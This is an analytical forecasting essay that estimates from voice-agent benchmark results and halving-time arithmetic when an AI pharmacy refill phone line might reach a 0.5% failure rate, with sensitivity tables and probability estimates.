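Going from 10% to 0.5% is a twentyfold reduction, or about 4.3 halvings (log₂ 20). That takes about 26 months at six months per halving and about 52 months at twelve.

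The starting rate of 10% is also an assumption, though test results give it some support. In the Speech Agent Arena, participants used speech agents for 15 tasks, such as booking a dental check-up or ordering pizza. On Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, the best system completed 94.7% of these tasks, and OpenAI's model from August 2025 completed 89.4%. These results suggest a failure rate of 5–10% on simple requests. The public would be harder to serve than paid volunteers, and the organisers excluded calls in which a participant strayed from the task.

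Drug names could make the starting rate much worse. *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tested whether voice agents could collect one missing detail by phone and record it exactly. It repeated each task on an ordinary line, on a noisy line and with interruptions. The agents succeeded under all three conditions in 60% of tasks involving dates, but in only 2% of those involving drug names. A text agent completed every task, so the voice agents' difficulty was in hearing the details and correcting mistakes.

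When the agents checked a detail they had got wrong, they corrected it only 24–37% of the time. A strict script for spelling and reading back each answer raised success by 14 to 31 percentage points in all three conditions and added less than half a minute to each call.

Unlike the agents in this study, which had no list of drugs to choose from, a refill line can look up the caller's prescriptions and may only have to tell half a dozen names apart. This makes 10% plausible for refills, except when a patient takes drugs with similar names, such as buspirone and bupropion.

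Keeping the domain narrow also helps. In tests by Meyer and colleagues, agents succeeded on 56% of calls with two requests but 24% of calls with four. A customer who wants a refill, an answer about insurance and a change of address is much harder to serve than one who only wants a refill.

### How long does a halving take?

The halving time is the least certain input. In Sierra's figures for *τ-Voice*, the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, so the failure rate fell from 70% to 33%. But when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the April model, it scored 52.1%. Using that score with the same starting point doubles the halving time.

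*CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of office tasks, reports that the best agent's success rate rose from a fifth to two-thirds within the year. The gains came from closed models. Six models with downloadable weights scored between 14% and 32% regardless of when they came out, so a supplier relying on them might have seen no improvement.

The table applies the formula in reverse to these and several earlier results.

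| Test or service | Failure rate | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone-company tasks, text | 51% to 1.3% | 6 months | 1 month |
| τ-Voice, Sierra's scores | 70% to 33% | 8 months | 7 months |
| CoworkerBench, text | 80% to 33% | Up to 11 months | Under 9 months |
| Speech Agent Arena | 10.6% to 5.3% | About 12 months | 12 months |
| Bank tasks, text | 75% to 49% | Under 9 months | About 14 months |
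| τ-Voice, ending with Artificial Analysis' score | 70% to 48% | 8 months | 15 months |
| McDonald's voice ordering | 15% to 10% | 5 years | 9 years |

These figures range from one month to nine years, but neither extreme is a good guide for forecasting a refill line. The phone-company tasks were a fixed set done in text, and McDonald's changed suppliers and had no system in its restaurants for part of the period. The voice tests suggest 7 to 15 months, so a forecast of six months is optimistic and one of twelve months is well within the range.

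The Speech Agent Arena is the most relevant comparison because it used human callers and started with a failure rate near 10%. But the 95% confidence intervals for its two success rates (85.2–92.6% and 91.5–96.8%) overlap, so the true improvement could have been much larger than measured or close to zero. On Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, the best success rate has since risen only to 94.8%. If failures halved every six months, they would have fallen from 5.3% to about 3.6% between August and December, and the arena is too small to rule out such a drop.

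### From a good model to a working phone line

A lab may have a good enough model well before a pharmacy chain offers a good enough service. AJMC's *What Health Care Leaders Have Learned From Deploying AI* (2026) reports that far more health care organisations call AI a priority than have put it into use. Wendy's took 16 months to expand its AI system from one restaurant to 36. But a pharmacy that already has a voice line may be able to switch to a better model fairly quickly. A lag of 6 to 24 months, including the three months of service the audit requires, is an assumption based on these examples.

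If we count from December 2026, a six-month halving time and a six-month lag give a date of August 2029. A nine-month halving time and a one-year lag give March 2031, and a 15-month halving time and a two-year lag give May 2034.

To find out which input matters most, take the 2031 case, which is 51 months away, and change one input at a time.

| Input | Values tried | Months from December 2026 | Difference |
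|---|---|---|---|
| Halving time | 6 to 15 months | 38 to 77 | 39 months |
| Starting failure rate | 5% to 20% | 42 to 60 | 18 months |
| Target | 1% to 0.25% | 42 to 60 | 18 months |
| Deployment lag | 6 to 24 months | 45 to 63 | 18 months |

The halving time affects the date about twice as much as any other input. Starting the line at 5% instead of 10% would change the date by only nine months.

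The formula could also be wrong in ways that changing its inputs can't fix. Suppose 0.3% of calls fail because the pharmacy's own records are out of date, which a better model can't correct. The remaining failures would have to fall from 9.7% to 0.2%, which takes 5.6 halvings instead of 4.3 and adds about a year. If such calls made up 1% of the total, the line would have only about a 1% chance of passing, even with a perfect model, until somebody fixed the records.

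Brooks would probably expect a much longer wait. His rule for robots allows ten years for each tenfold reduction in failures, or about three years per halving. By that rule, the refill line would become reliable around 2040. Software has mostly improved faster, although McDonald's software has not.

Most of these complications would delay the date, so the median should be later than March 2031. If somebody does the audit, a reasonable forecast is a 10% chance by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2032 and 75% by the end of 2036. These probabilities are a judgement based on the calculation. Someone who expects voice agents to improve as quickly as text agents did on the phone-company tasks should choose much earlier dates.

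A pharmacy chain could narrow the range by grading 1,000 calls now and another 1,000 in six months. If the failure rate starts at 10%, it should fall to 5% in that time if it halves every six months, or to 7.1% if it halves every twelve. Samples of that size would usually be enough to tell the two apart.
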